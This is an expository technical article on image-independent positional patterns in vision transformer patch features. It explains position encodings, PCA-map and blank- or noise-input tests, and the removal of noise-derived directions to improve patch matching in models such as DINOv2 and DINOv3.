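# Evidence that vision transformer patch features carry image-independent positional patterns

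## Patch features and how a vision transformer encodes position

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and computes a vector, the patch feature, for each one. These vectors, arranged in the same grid as the patches, form a feature map, which other software uses to segment the image, find objects in it or estimate depth. Most of a feature map depends on the image's content, but part of it can depend on patch position instead, so two unrelated images can produce maps with the same ramp, or the same lattice of stray patches, in the same place. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, ran video frames with very different content through a model and found artifacts that stayed in the same place while the scene changed. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, found single feature dimensions that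 form a ramp across the image whether it is a satellite photograph or an electron micrograph of a nickel alloy.

These positional patterns can cause segmentation errors. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a small classifier on a few labelled pixels to segment micrographs of battery electrodes. It made errors at the centre or bottom of the image because it had fitted to location as well as material.

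### From patches to features

Nearly all current models keep the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, set out. An image of $H \times W$ pixels, cut into patches $P$ pixels wide, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224-pixel square with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. The model flattens the pixels of patch $i$ into a list $x^i$ and multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$, which produces a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size). To this it adds a second vector $p^i$, which depends only on the patch's place in the grid:

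$$z_0^i = x^i E + p^i$$

One more vector, the class token, joins the sequence and collects a summary of the whole image. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the Base size. Each layer has two steps:

$$z'_l = z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1})), \qquad z_l = z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_l))$$

Here LN (layer normalisation) rescales each vector, and the MLP is a small network that processes every patch separately. Attention is the only step in which patches exchange information. From each vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Patch $i$ then receives a weighted sum of all the values, with weights

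$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Several such operations, called heads, run side by side. After the last layer and a final normalisation, the vectors at the $N$ patch positions are the patch features.

Each layer adds its result to its input, so the position vector $p^i$ has a direct path from the network's input to its output. Yang and colleagues stress that the position vectors do not depend on the image, yet mix with its content and pass through the whole network.

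The formulas for attention and the MLP do not depend on a patch's position. Without $p^i$, shuffling the patches would only shuffle the features, and two identical patches in one image would have identical features. In a plain vision transformer, information about location itself can therefore enter only through the position encoding, the mechanism that gives the model each patch's position. This does not determine how much of that information remains in the output, or in what form.

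### Position encodings

The oldest scheme, described above, adds learned vectors once at the input. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, nearby patches have similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. The input therefore has a grid-like structure that doesn't depend on the image. For an image larger than those in training, the usual practice is to interpolate the learned vectors over the bigger grid, which stretches any pattern they contain. Some models instead use fixed sine and cosine waves, also added once at the input.

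RoPE (rotary position encoding) adds nothing to the patch vectors. It acts inside every attention layer, where it splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the patch's position. If a query sits at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, and $R$ stands for the rotation, then

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q) \cdot (R_{n\theta}\,k) = q \cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

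With RoPE, position affects the attention score only through the offset $n-m$. Different pairs of query and key components rotate at different speeds, so some are sensitive to short offsets and others to long ones. In images, the "axial" form rotates some pairs by column and others by row. The output of attention can still depend on a patch's absolute location, because a patch on the left edge has no patches to its left, while one in the middle has patches on both sides.

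ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is simpler still. It lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two patches:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m \cdot \mathrm{dist}(i,j)\right)$$

The slope $m$ can differ between heads. Nearby patches get more weight, regardless of direction. In their version for images, Pawlowsky and colleagues fix the slope at 1 and measure distance as if the left edge joined the right and the top joined the bottom. Every patch then has the same set of distances to the others, so these distances no longer distinguish edge patches from central ones. None of the standard models below uses ALiBi, but the evidence includes two of them that the same group retrained with it.

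### The models

Most of the evidence comes from eight models. Yang and colleagues list four of them (DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and DeiT III) as using learned vectors to encode position.

- DINO trains a student network to match a teacher network across large and small crops of the same image. The teacher is a moving average of the student, according to a summary in *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026). It uses learned vectors.
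- DINOv2 keeps this whole-image objective and adds one at patch level, in which the student reconstructs the teacher's features for hidden patches. It also uses learned vectors.
- DINOv3 has the DINOv2 objectives plus "Gram anchoring", a penalty that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint of the model. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, switched to RoPE. They give patches coordinates between −1 and 1 and rescale that box by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 during training.
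- MAE (masked autoencoder) removes a random 75% of the patches, encodes the rest and trains a small decoder to rebuild the missing pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, add fixed sine-cosine vectors at the input.
- CLIP learns to match images with the text that accompanies them, and uses learned vectors.
- DeiT learns to predict image class labels, also with learned vectors.
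- EVA-02 predicts, for the 40% of patches that training hides, the features that a CLIP model with a billion parameters computes for them. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *EVA-02*, replaced position vectors at the input with two-dimensional RoPE.
- SAM outputs the outline of an object when a user marks it with a point or a box. Its image encoder, as *Segment Anything* (2023) describes it, starts from an MAE model and turns a 1024-pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of 256-number features. It has learned vectors and also, according to *SAM 2* (2024), relative position biases in every layer of the encoder.

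Pawlowsky and colleagues list MAE's encoding as learned, but He and colleagues' account of their own model is more authoritative. The rescaling in DINOv3 is relevant because Siméoni and colleagues say they developed a regularisation technique "to avoid positional artifacts", so they knew of the problem. SAM differs from the plain design because most of its attention layers work within windows of 14 × 14 patches. The patches available for attention are arranged differently around a patch at the edge of a window than around one in the middle, which gives the model a second way to encode location.

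A difference in positional pattern between any two of the listed models could have several causes. The DINO family and MAE learn from images alone, while the other four depend on labels, captions or outlines, directly or through a teacher model. The models also differ in position encoding, size and training data.

### Content, position and their interaction

To say what a positional pattern is, it helps to split the output of the model. Yang and colleagues write it as a sum of three terms:

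$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{pos}) + h(x, E_{pos})$$

The content term $f$ depends on the image $x$, and the position term $g$ depends only on the position encoding $E_{pos}$. The interaction term $h$ covers whatever depends on both, such as a ramp that is steep in dark images and shallow in bright ones. RoPE and ALiBi have no position vector to put into $g$, but the split still makes sense if $E_{pos}$ stands for the patch's location. The positional pattern is the set of values $g$ takes across the patch grid.

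The equation does not determine the three terms uniquely. Adding a constant vector to $g$ and subtracting it from $f$ leaves the sum unchanged, so only differences between locations are meaningful. If $h$ has the same average at some location over all images, that average cannot be distinguished from part of $g$. Any measurement must therefore separate the terms by convention. Yang and colleagues do this by learning the terms from many crops of one image, with a penalty that keeps the interaction small.

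Strictly, a pattern is "image-independent" if its value at each location is the same for every image. This assumes a fixed input size, because changing the size changes the grid of locations. Real models meet the condition only approximately. Yang and colleagues describe artifacts that persist with minor variation between images, so in practice what matters is how large $g$ is compared with the other two terms.

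The condition is stronger than requiring that position can be decoded from the features. If a model produced a left-to-right ramp in every image, but the ramp rose in half of them and fell in the other half, a patch's position would be easy to decode within any single image. But the ramps would cancel in the average, so $g$ would be zero and all positional information would belong to $h$. Decoding can also succeed on content alone because of photographer bias, the tendency of content to correlate with location in photographs, as when sky fills the top. A high decoding score on one image therefore does not establish a fixed pattern. Evidence for one has to come from comparing images or from inputs that have no content.

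### Four basic tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each long vector to a few numbers. It subtracts the mean feature and finds the direction along which the features vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers usually display the first three components as red, green and blue, which turns a feature map into a colour picture. A pattern with little variance may not appear in those three components.

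The k-means method sorts features into $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each feature to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres and on the scale of each feature dimension, so Pawlowsky and colleagues first standardise every dimension and then run the method from 15 different sets of starting centres.

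Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers, plus a constant. A coordinate probe is a linear regression that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its feature. Its usual score is

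$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true coordinate, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true coordinates. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0.

On the data used for fitting, least squares cannot give an $R^2$ below 0, because it can always predict the mean. On held-out patches, $R^2$ can be negative even when the predictions increase in the right direction. For example, if three patches are at 0, 0.5 and 1 and the predictions are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the spacing is exactly right and every prediction is 0.5 too high, which gives an $R^2$ of −0.5.

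Overfitting has the same effect, and the risk is considerable in this field. Pawlowsky and colleagues fit their probes to about 2.5% of the patches in an image. For micrographs 600 to 800 pixels wide and 14-pixel patches, that is roughly 45 to 80 patches, while the small DINOv2 has 384 feature dimensions. With more weights than training patches, a probe can fit those patches perfectly even if the features hold no positional information, so only its score on held-out patches is informative.

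## Looking for fixed patterns in PCA maps

A pattern that recurs in unrelated images is often visible at a glance in PCA maps, the colour pictures described above. The method needs no labels and takes a few lines of code. But it doesn't produce a score, and changing the settings used to make the maps can make a pattern appear or disappear.

### The procedure

Take several images with unrelated content and resize them all to the same dimensions, so that every image has the same patch grid. Then, for each image:

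1. Run the image through the model and keep the $N$ patch features $f_1, \dots, f_N$, without the class token.
2. Compute their mean $\mu$ and subtract it from each feature.
3. Compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i-\mu)(f_i-\mu)^\top$ and find its three leading eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, v_3$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$.
4. Give each patch three numbers, $c_i^{(k)} = (f_i-\mu)\cdot v_k$.
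5. Stretch each set of numbers to the range of a colour, and draw the patches in their grid positions with the three sets as red, green and blue.

The last step is to compare the maps side by side and look for shapes that stay in the same place while the content changes. It also helps to note the share of variance the maps show, $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)/\sum_k \lambda_k$, since they leave out the rest.

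Pawlowsky and colleagues apply this method to images of 518 × 518 pixels. The small DINOv2 divides each image into a 37 × 37 grid of 1,369 patches, and PCA reduces each patch's features from 384 numbers to three.

### Settings that change the picture

Fitting PCA to each image separately gives different directions $v_k$ for each, so red in one map may not mean the same thing as red in another. A joint fit pools the patches of all the images and uses the same three directions throughout, which makes the colours comparable. However, differences between whole images, such as a dog and a landscape, also count as variance and may dominate the first component. Subtracting each image's mean from its patches before pooling removes these differences.

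Scaling matters even more. Some researchers standardise every feature dimension to unit variance before fitting PCA. Pawlowsky and colleagues drew the same features with and without this step, and positional patterns looked weaker with it, especially in microscope images. As a made-up example, suppose that 4 of 384 dimensions contain the same ramp, each with 50 times the variance of any other dimension. Before scaling, the ramp accounts for 200 of 580 units of variance, about a third, and will probably dominate the first component. After scaling, it accounts for 4 of 384 units, about 1%, and may not appear in the top three components. The pattern is still in the features, and Pawlowsky and colleagues warn that a classifier or clustering method can still pick it up. The unscaled map is therefore the better starting point for detecting positional patterns, with the scaled map as a comparison.

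Image resolution and patch size determine how many patches a map contains. When Siméoni and colleagues compared models with 14-pixel and 16-pixel patches, they used images of 1120 × 840 and 1280 × 960 pixels respectively, so that every map was 80 × 60 patches. Without this matching, one map is coarser than the other, and a fine lattice may be visible in only one. Models with learned position vectors also interpolate those vectors when the input size changes, so a pattern seen at one size may look different at another.

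The last setting is which vectors to draw. Many published maps show the keys from inside an attention layer instead of the patch features. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) found that in DINO's intermediate layers, keys and queries depend more on location than values and layer outputs do. A ramp in a map of keys is therefore weak evidence of a ramp in the patch features.

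### What the maps show, by model

Yang and colleagues drew PCA maps for a range of models, mostly of Base size, and found visible artifacts in DINOv2, DeiT III, CLIP and EVA-02. The first version of their paper classed each model's artifacts as strong or mild, and rated MAE's as mild. Pawlowsky and colleagues compared small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The DINOv2 they used has registers, extra vectors that the model can use as scratch space and that users discard afterwards.

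| Model | Visible pattern in the output | Observed by |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Clear artifacts tied to position | Yang and colleagues |
| DINOv2 with registers | Weaker artifacts than in DINOv2, but more than in DINO or MAE | Yang and colleagues, first version |
| DINOv2 with registers | Some edge effects | Pawlowsky and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | Ramps | Pawlowsky and colleagues |
| DeiT III, CLIP | Noticeable artifacts | Yang and colleagues |
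| EVA-02 | Clear artifacts that resemble CLIP's | Yang and colleagues |
| DINO, MAE | Smooth patterns, hard to see in single images but more prominent in videos | Yang and colleagues, first version |

All of these judgements were made by eye, which favours patterns with sharp edges. A lattice of stray patches stands out against a photograph, whereas a gentle ramp blends into it. This may explain why the maps disagree with the coordinate probes fitted by Pawlowsky and colleagues, which predicted patch position well from MAE features and poorly from CLIP features, the reverse of what the maps suggest. A linear probe easily picks up a smooth ramp but can make little use of a lattice, because the lattice does not rise steadily in any direction. A model whose map looks clean may therefore still carry positional patterns.

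The most direct visual evidence that some artifacts are fixed is still the video test by Yang and colleagues, because a pattern caused by an object should move with it. They first wrote that the artifacts "maintain a consistent relative position", then qualified this with "largely" in the final version of the paper. They did not measure the agreement between frames in either version. Frames of one video can also share a horizon, a caption or dark corners from the lens, so a repeat of the test should include frames from unrelated videos. It should also fit one PCA to all the frames, because otherwise the colours can switch from one frame to the next.

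### How the pattern changes with depth

In an early account of position in DINO's layers, Amir and colleagues passed 18 photographs of animal faces through DINO and through a vision transformer trained on class labels, then applied PCA to the keys of one layer at a time. They drew the first component separately and the next three in colour. Patches grouped mostly by location in shallow layers and by content in deep layers, where a dog was distinct from its background. Intermediate layers showed both. They chose middle layers for matching points between two images because those features still carry some position. However, animal faces tend to fill the middle of the frame, so some of the apparent position in these maps could be content.

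How positional information changes with depth varies between models. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) coloured patches by cluster instead of by principal component, using clusters shared across images. In DINO's keys, position dominated layers 2 and 3 and then faded, as Amir and colleagues had found. In MAE's keys it became strong only from about layer 5, and in DINOv3's keys it was strong throughout. The layer outputs were less positional than the keys in all three models, except that a strong pattern appeared abruptly in the last layers of DINOv3.

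In DINOv2, the form of the pattern also changes with depth: Yang and colleagues mapped all 12 layers of the Base model and found smooth patterns in the early layers and fine-grained ones in the late layers. They observed similar patterns in models from Small to Large, and the patterns resemble the maps the model produces from an input of zeros. Checking only the last layer of DINOv2 could therefore miss a broad ramp in an earlier layer, which matters for software that uses intermediate layers.

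### Which images reveal it

Fixed patterns that are faint in the PCA map of a dog photograph can be obvious in the map of an electron micrograph. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that the edge effects of DINOv2 and the ramps of DINOv3 were more of a problem in satellite photographs than in photographs of dogs, and worse still in micrographs. They explain that features vary less on images unlike the training data, so the positional part makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

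For example, a positional ramp might have a variance of 5 in every image. If the three strongest content directions in a dog photograph have variances of 20, 12 and 8, the ramp is the fourth component, and a map of the first three does not show it. If those in a micrograph have variances of 4, 2 and 1, the ramp is the first component. The ramp is equally strong in both images, so a pattern that is more visible in one map is not necessarily stronger in that image.

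Plain areas of a photograph, such as sky or a blank wall, are the places to check for fixed patterns. In *ElasticDino*, Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) searched 1,000 ImageNet photographs for regions of nearly constant colour and found large enough ones in about 10%. In those regions they measured how sharply each feature dimension changes from place to place, and whether different dimensions change sharply in the same places. The correlation between dimensions was 0.29 for DINOv2 and 0.30 for DINOv3, while the correlation between the features and the image was 0.11 and 0.12. At real edges in the image, the gap narrowed for DINOv2, to 0.17 and 0.15, and for DINOv3 the correlation with the image was the higher of the two.

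Many feature dimensions thus share the same spurious boundaries, and PCA tends to pick out such shared variation. Mizrahi and colleagues attribute much of this variation to position encoding, the only input that varies across a uniform area. But they computed the correlations within single images, so they cannot establish that the boundaries recur in the same places across images. Part of the effect could also come from high-norm tokens, which are patch features with abnormally large magnitudes that also tend to occur in plain backgrounds.

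### How the maps mislead

Three colours can show only a small part of a pattern that extends over many directions. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) used white noise to find the directions in which a model produces spatial patterns even when the image has no content. In the final-layer keys of the Base models, they found about 60 such directions in DINOv2 (8% of the total) and about 15 in DINOv3 (2%). On natural photographs, these directions hold 53% of the variance in DINOv2 and 65% in DINOv3. Content also varies along them, so not all of that variance is due to position. Still, a pattern could easily continue into a fourth or a tenth component, so drawing the next few components in grey, one at a time, is an easy precaution.

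The colours in a PCA map are arbitrary. If $v_k$ is a principal direction, so is $-v_k$, so three components have eight possible combinations of signs. There are also six ways to assign the components to red, green and blue, so the same features have 48 equally valid pictures. Siméoni and colleagues went through all the combinations and printed "the visually most compelling one". That is harmless in an illustration, but it means that readers can't tell from published colours whether two maps agree.

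The arbitrary signs cause a more serious problem when PCA is fitted to each image separately. Each fit can flip a ramp, so the model imagined earlier, whose ramp rises in half of all images and falls in the rest, would produce maps just like those of a model with a fixed ramp. Telling the two models apart requires a joint fit or another way of keeping the directions the same across images.

A few extreme patches can dominate a principal component, because variance grows with the square of distance. In a grid of 1,369 patches, ten patches that lie 30 units from the rest produce a variance of about 6.5, while a ramp across the whole image with a standard deviation of 2 has a variance of only 4. The map then shows ten bright dots on an even background. Leaving these patches out of the fit and clipping the most extreme values before assigning colours make the variation among the other patches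 visible again.

Lastly, real scenes contain gradients, and photographer bias makes some of them recur. Yu and colleagues found this bias even in the labels people drew for the COCO-Stuff photographs, so a model with no positional pattern would still produce maps with a recurring layout. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with ALiBi, which made its positional pattern much weaker, but the features of one dog photograph still show a vertical gradient. They attribute it to depth of field, the change from sharp to blurred with distance from the camera.

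Mirroring the image helps to distinguish a gradient in the scene from a fixed positional ramp, because only the scene gradient flips with the image. This test fails for patterns that are symmetric about the centre, since a fixed ring and a centred object both look the same after mirroring. Images with no preferred direction, such as micrographs of a uniform material, avoid most of this problem. Ordinary texture photographs are less reliable, as some used by Pawlowsky and colleagues contain gradients of colour, contrast or depth.

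## Feeding the model blank and noise images

Scene gradients and photographer bias complicate every PCA map of a real photograph. A blank image has neither, so any structure in its feature map must come from the model. The test needs no dataset and only one pass through the network. However, nobody uses these models on blank images, so a pattern found this way matters only if it also appears in photographs.

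### What blank and noise inputs isolate

In a blank image every patch has the same pixels, so $x^iE$ is the same vector $c$ for all of them, and patch $i$ enters the first layer as

$$z_0^i = c + p^i$$

When a blank image is fed to a model that adds position vectors at the input, the patches differ only in their position vectors $p^i$, so any variation across the output is due to position. Some researchers use a "zero tensor", an array of zeros in place of the pixel values. This usually represents a plain image in the average colour of the training data, not a black one, because most models expect images with that average already subtracted.

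With RoPE there is no $p^i$, and a blank image can hide a pattern. All patches start out identical, so they share one value vector $v$, and a weighted average of identical vectors is again $v$, whatever the weights. If patches attended only to each other, they would stay identical through every layer. The map would be flat even if the model had strong edge effects on photographs. The class token breaks the tie. If patch $i$ puts weight $a_i$ on it, an attention head returns

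$$(1-a_i)\,v + a_i\,v_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

and $a_i$ can differ between edge and central patches. Registers can have the same effect. A flat map from a blank image is therefore weak evidence that a RoPE model has no positional pattern.

In a Gaussian noise image, each pixel is an independent random number drawn from a bell curve. The patches differ from one another, which removes this limitation, but no part of the image differs systematically from any other. The feature map of a single noise image still contains random speckle. Comparing it with the map of a second noise image helps identify the positional part, because only that part recurs in the same places.

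### Zeros in DINOv2

Yang and colleagues fed a zero tensor to the Base DINOv2 and plotted the resulting features beside those from a photograph of a cat. The output for the zeros consisted mostly of the same kind of artifacts. They repeated the comparison at all 12 layers. The artifacts change form from layer to layer, but at every layer those in the cat's map resembled the map from the zeros. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation than if the maps had matched at only one layer.

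They ran the same comparison on Base versions of several other models and found the artifacts in almost all layers. The zero-tensor maps also look like the positional term that their denoising method extracts from many crops of a real image.

All these comparisons were visual. Anyone repeating the test can put a number on the resemblance. Let $f_i$ be the features of a photograph, $z_i$ those of the blank input, and $\bar f$ and $\bar z$ their means over the grid. Then

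$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)\cdot(z_i-\bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \|f_i-\bar f\|^2\,\sum_i \|z_i-\bar z\|^2}}$$

is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. A value clearly above 0 in many unrelated photographs would mean that the blank pattern is present in all of them.

### False matches in DINOv3

Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, went further and used a noise image to correct the features of real photographs. Their task was in-context segmentation: given one image in which someone has marked an object, find the same kind of object in another. This depends on matching patches between images, so they checked how well DINOv3 does it. They took the feature $p^r$ of one marked point in the first image and compared it with every patch feature $F_i^t$ of the second:

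$$\mathrm{sim}(i) = F_i^t \cdot p^r$$

This similarity should be high only where the second image shows the same thing as the original point. The maps had a second bright area around the original point's coordinates, regardless of what the second image showed there. In an example on Cuttano and colleagues' code page, the marked point is on a bird's tail. The map is bright on the tail of the bird in the second image, but also over the left part of that image.

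The same thing happened when they marked a whole object and averaged its patch features. Most of the false matches fell in plain background, where there is little content to outweigh position. DINOv2's false matches were much weaker, a difference they tentatively attribute to the Gram anchoring in DINOv3's training.

### Removing the noise directions

PCA maps of plain and very simple images suggested to Cuttano and colleagues that the positional part of DINOv3's features lies in a small, stable set of directions. They estimate these directions from noise and delete them from real features, as follows:

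1. Draw a noise image of the same size as the real ones. At 1024 × 1024 pixels and 16-pixel patches, the grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
2. Run it through the model and stack the patch features as the rows of a matrix $F^{\mathrm{noise}}$, with one column per feature dimension (1,024 in the Large model).
3. Apply singular value decomposition, $F^{\mathrm{noise}} = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions in feature space, all at right angles to each other and ordered by how much of the features' squared length they hold.
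4. Keep the first $s$ columns of $V$ as a matrix $B$.
5. Remove those directions from the features $F$ of every real image: $\tilde F = F(I - BB^\top)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The matrix $B$ needs to be computed only once per model. Singular value decomposition resembles PCA but does not subtract the mean first, so the first direction may largely reflect the average noise feature, which is the same at every position and has no positional pattern. *FoRIS* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later method for the same task, subtracts the mean before the decomposition and uses an input of zeros instead of noise.

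A small example shows why the projection can help. Suppose patch A has a positional component of +3 and a content component of length 2. Patch B, at the same place in another image, has the same positional component but unrelated content, with a content component of length 2 at right angles to A's. Patch C has the same content as A but sits on the opposite side, so its positional component is −3. The cosine similarity is 9/13 (about 0.69) between A and B and −5/13 (about −0.38) between A and C, so A matches B instead of C. Removing the positional component changes these similarities to 0 and 1, so A matches C.

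### The effect on real photographs

If the noise directions were active only on noise images, features from photographs would have almost no component along them, so $FBB^\top$ would be close to zero and step 5 would change almost nothing. A clear change in performance on photographs therefore means that some of these directions are active there too, and an improvement means that the feature components along them interfere with matching.

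Cuttano and colleagues measured this on SPair-71k, a benchmark of photograph pairs with corresponding points labelled. For every labelled point in one photograph, they picked the most similar patch in the other. The score is the percentage of points matched to within a given distance of the correct place, with that distance set as a fraction of a reference size. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after they removed the noise directions.

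| Model | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 | Within 0.15 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 53.2 → 55.6 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| DINOv3 Base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 54.0 → 59.9 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| DINOv3 Large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 60.3 → 62.1 | 66.4 → 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 34.4 → 34.7 | 50.5 → 50.8 | – | 66.8 → 67.1 |

Every score rose, and Base gained far more than Small or Large. The gain for Base grew with the threshold, from 3.1 points to 6.6. This suggests that many of the corrected errors were large, with the match in the wrong part of the image. DINOv3 Base did worse than DINOv2 at every shared threshold before the correction, but was nearly level with it at the two wider ones afterwards.

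The DINOv2 scores rose by only 0.3 points, although Yang and colleagues saw strong artifacts in the same model's maps. Both results can hold because a matching score changes only if the positional component is large enough to alter which patch is most similar. A visible lattice of stray patches could leave most labelled points unaffected. The small gain means that these directions do little harm to matching in DINOv2, but its features could still contain a positional pattern.

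Removing the noise directions also improved segmentation. The usual score is mIoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. It rose by 3.1 points (from 54.5 to 57.6) on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and by 2.7 on PASCAL-Part, where the targets are parts of objects. Cuttano and colleagues also added the step to GF-SAM, an existing method that matches points and passes them to SAM. With DINOv3 features, GF-SAM's score rose on all nine datasets, by 1.8 points on average. The researchers use the corrected features only to match one image with another. They keep the original features to group patches within an image, because positional information helps there.

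### How many directions to remove

As $s$ increases from zero, the segmentation score rises, levels off, and then falls when the projection removes too much. Cuttano and colleagues chose $s = 500$ for segmentation, almost half of the Large model's 1,024 dimensions. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the positional subspace as low-dimensional.

In their published code, Cuttano and colleagues use a much smaller number. Their command for SPair-71k removes only 20 of the Base model's 768 dimensions, and the score at threshold 0.20 rises from 61.2 to 68.7. The starting score is higher than in the paper, so some other setting must also differ, and the larger gain may not be due to the choice of $s$. But removing 20 directions is evidently enough for most of the effect. For the Small model, the number must be below 500 because its features have only 384 dimensions. Lin and colleagues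 found a similar number of noise directions, about 15, in the keys of the Base DINOv3.

A likely explanation is that the first few directions hold the positional pattern and the next few hundred hold the model's response to random pixels. The features of photographs may vary little along the latter, so deleting them has almost no effect until $s$ becomes very large. To check this, each column of the matrix $U$ from step 3, which has one number per patch, can be drawn as a map on the patch grid. A positional direction should appear as a ramp, stripes or a ring, and should look the same for a second noise image, whereas a response to random pixels should appear as speckle that changes between noise images. The first column that shows only speckle is a sensible place to stop deleting directions.

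The exact choice of input matters less. When Cuttano and colleagues replaced the single noise image with 5 or 10 simple images, the COCO score rose from 57.6 to 57.7 in both cases. The pool included black and white images, noise, and horizontal and vertical gradients. But gradients have content that could add a ramp to the estimate, so a test for positional patterns should leave them out.

Hu and colleagues report similar gains on SPair-71k with directions computed from an all-zero input. At threshold 0.20, scores rose from 60.6 to 62.8 for Small, from 61.2 to 68.7 for Base and from 67.8 to 70.8 for Large. Their Base scores match those on the INSID3 code page at all four thresholds, so they probably ran the released code, and their results are not an independent replication.

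### Whether the removed directions are positional

Deleting any component that unrelated patches share can make matching more selective, so better matching does not by itself prove that the deleted directions hold position. *REBASE* (Gopal, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same projection to DINOv2 features but takes the directions from the background of the marked photograph. It describes the removed content as scene context, such as the grass that tends to surround sheep. It reports the best results among training-free methods on several benchmarks, though other parts of the method contribute to those results. A useful control would be to delete the same number of random directions, or the leading directions of ordinary photographs, and compare the gains.

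Two findings favour a positional interpretation. First, in the similarity maps, the bright area at the original point's coordinates fades after the projection, while the response on the object remains. The second finding comes from medical images, where the same organ tends to appear in the same place. If the deleted directions encode position, removing them should help less on these images, or even do harm.

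In *DINO-KNN*, Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub (2026) label each patch by a vote among the 15 most similar patches in the marked images. Like Cuttano and colleagues, they delete 500 directions from the Large DINOv3. With one marked image, this raised the average score from 40.3 to 44.3 on four sets of natural images, but only from 30.1 to 31.3 on four medical ones. With five marked images, the gain on the three ultrasound datasets disappeared. In Hu and colleagues' system, applying the removal to every image lowered the score on chest X-rays from 87.6 to 84.9, so they apply it only when the marked object and the second image are not already similar enough.

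The medical results are mixed. GF-SAM gained 3.9 points on chest X-rays from the same kind of removal, one of its larger improvements. On photographs of skin lesions, the removal step lowered the score of Hu and colleagues' bare baseline from 46.8 to 41.2 but raised that of their full system from 59.2 to 62.9. The rest of the pipeline evidently affects whether position helps or hurts, so a segmentation score is a rather indirect test for a positional pattern. Point matching on SPair-71k is a cleaner test because it uses the features directly.

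### Whether these inputs exaggerate the pattern

Blank and noise images are far from the training data, and layer normalisation is a specific reason to expect a stronger positional pattern from a blank input than from a photograph. Suppose that in a photograph the content part of a patch's input is four times as long as its position vector and at right angles to it. Position then makes up $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 24%, of the length of the rescaled vector. With an input of zeros, $c$ is close to zero and position makes up nearly all of the length. The first attention layer therefore receives a positional signal about four times as strong as with the photograph, and later layers build on that.

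The strength of a positional pattern on a blank image does not predict its strength on photographs. The share of variance explained by position is even less informative, because a blank image has no content to add variance of its own. Blank and noise images can show the pattern's form and the feature directions it occupies, but both need checking on real images.

The matching gains show that at least part of the pattern also occurs in real photographs. They don't show how much of it does, because some of the noise directions could be inactive in photographs, and deleting those would not change the score.

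Another experiment by Cuttano and colleagues gives some idea of how prominent the noise directions are in photographs. They fitted PCA to the features of COCO photographs, with and without those directions, kept only the leading components and repeated the matching test on SPair-71k. With 32 components, removing the noise directions raised the score by 7.8 points at threshold 0.10, and the gain shrank as they kept more components. So the noise directions are also present in the features of ordinary photographs, where they take up some of the highest-variance components but are of little use for matching.

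Real images also provide evidence. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system for operating an electron microscope automatically, compares DINOv3's patch features within micrographs. For each of 45 images, it measures the similarity of every patch to one patch at the edge and to one in the centre, then averages the maps. If the material looks much the same everywhere, averaging should largely cancel the effect of content, yet patches near the edge still resembled the edge patch, and those near the centre resembled the central one. The effect was stronger in later layers. Some of it could come from real similarity between neighbouring patches, which averaging does not remove, and micrographs are unusual inputs for a model trained mostly on photographs.

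To measure exaggeration directly, one could apply the same positional test, such as a coordinate probe, to noise images and real images and compare the scores.

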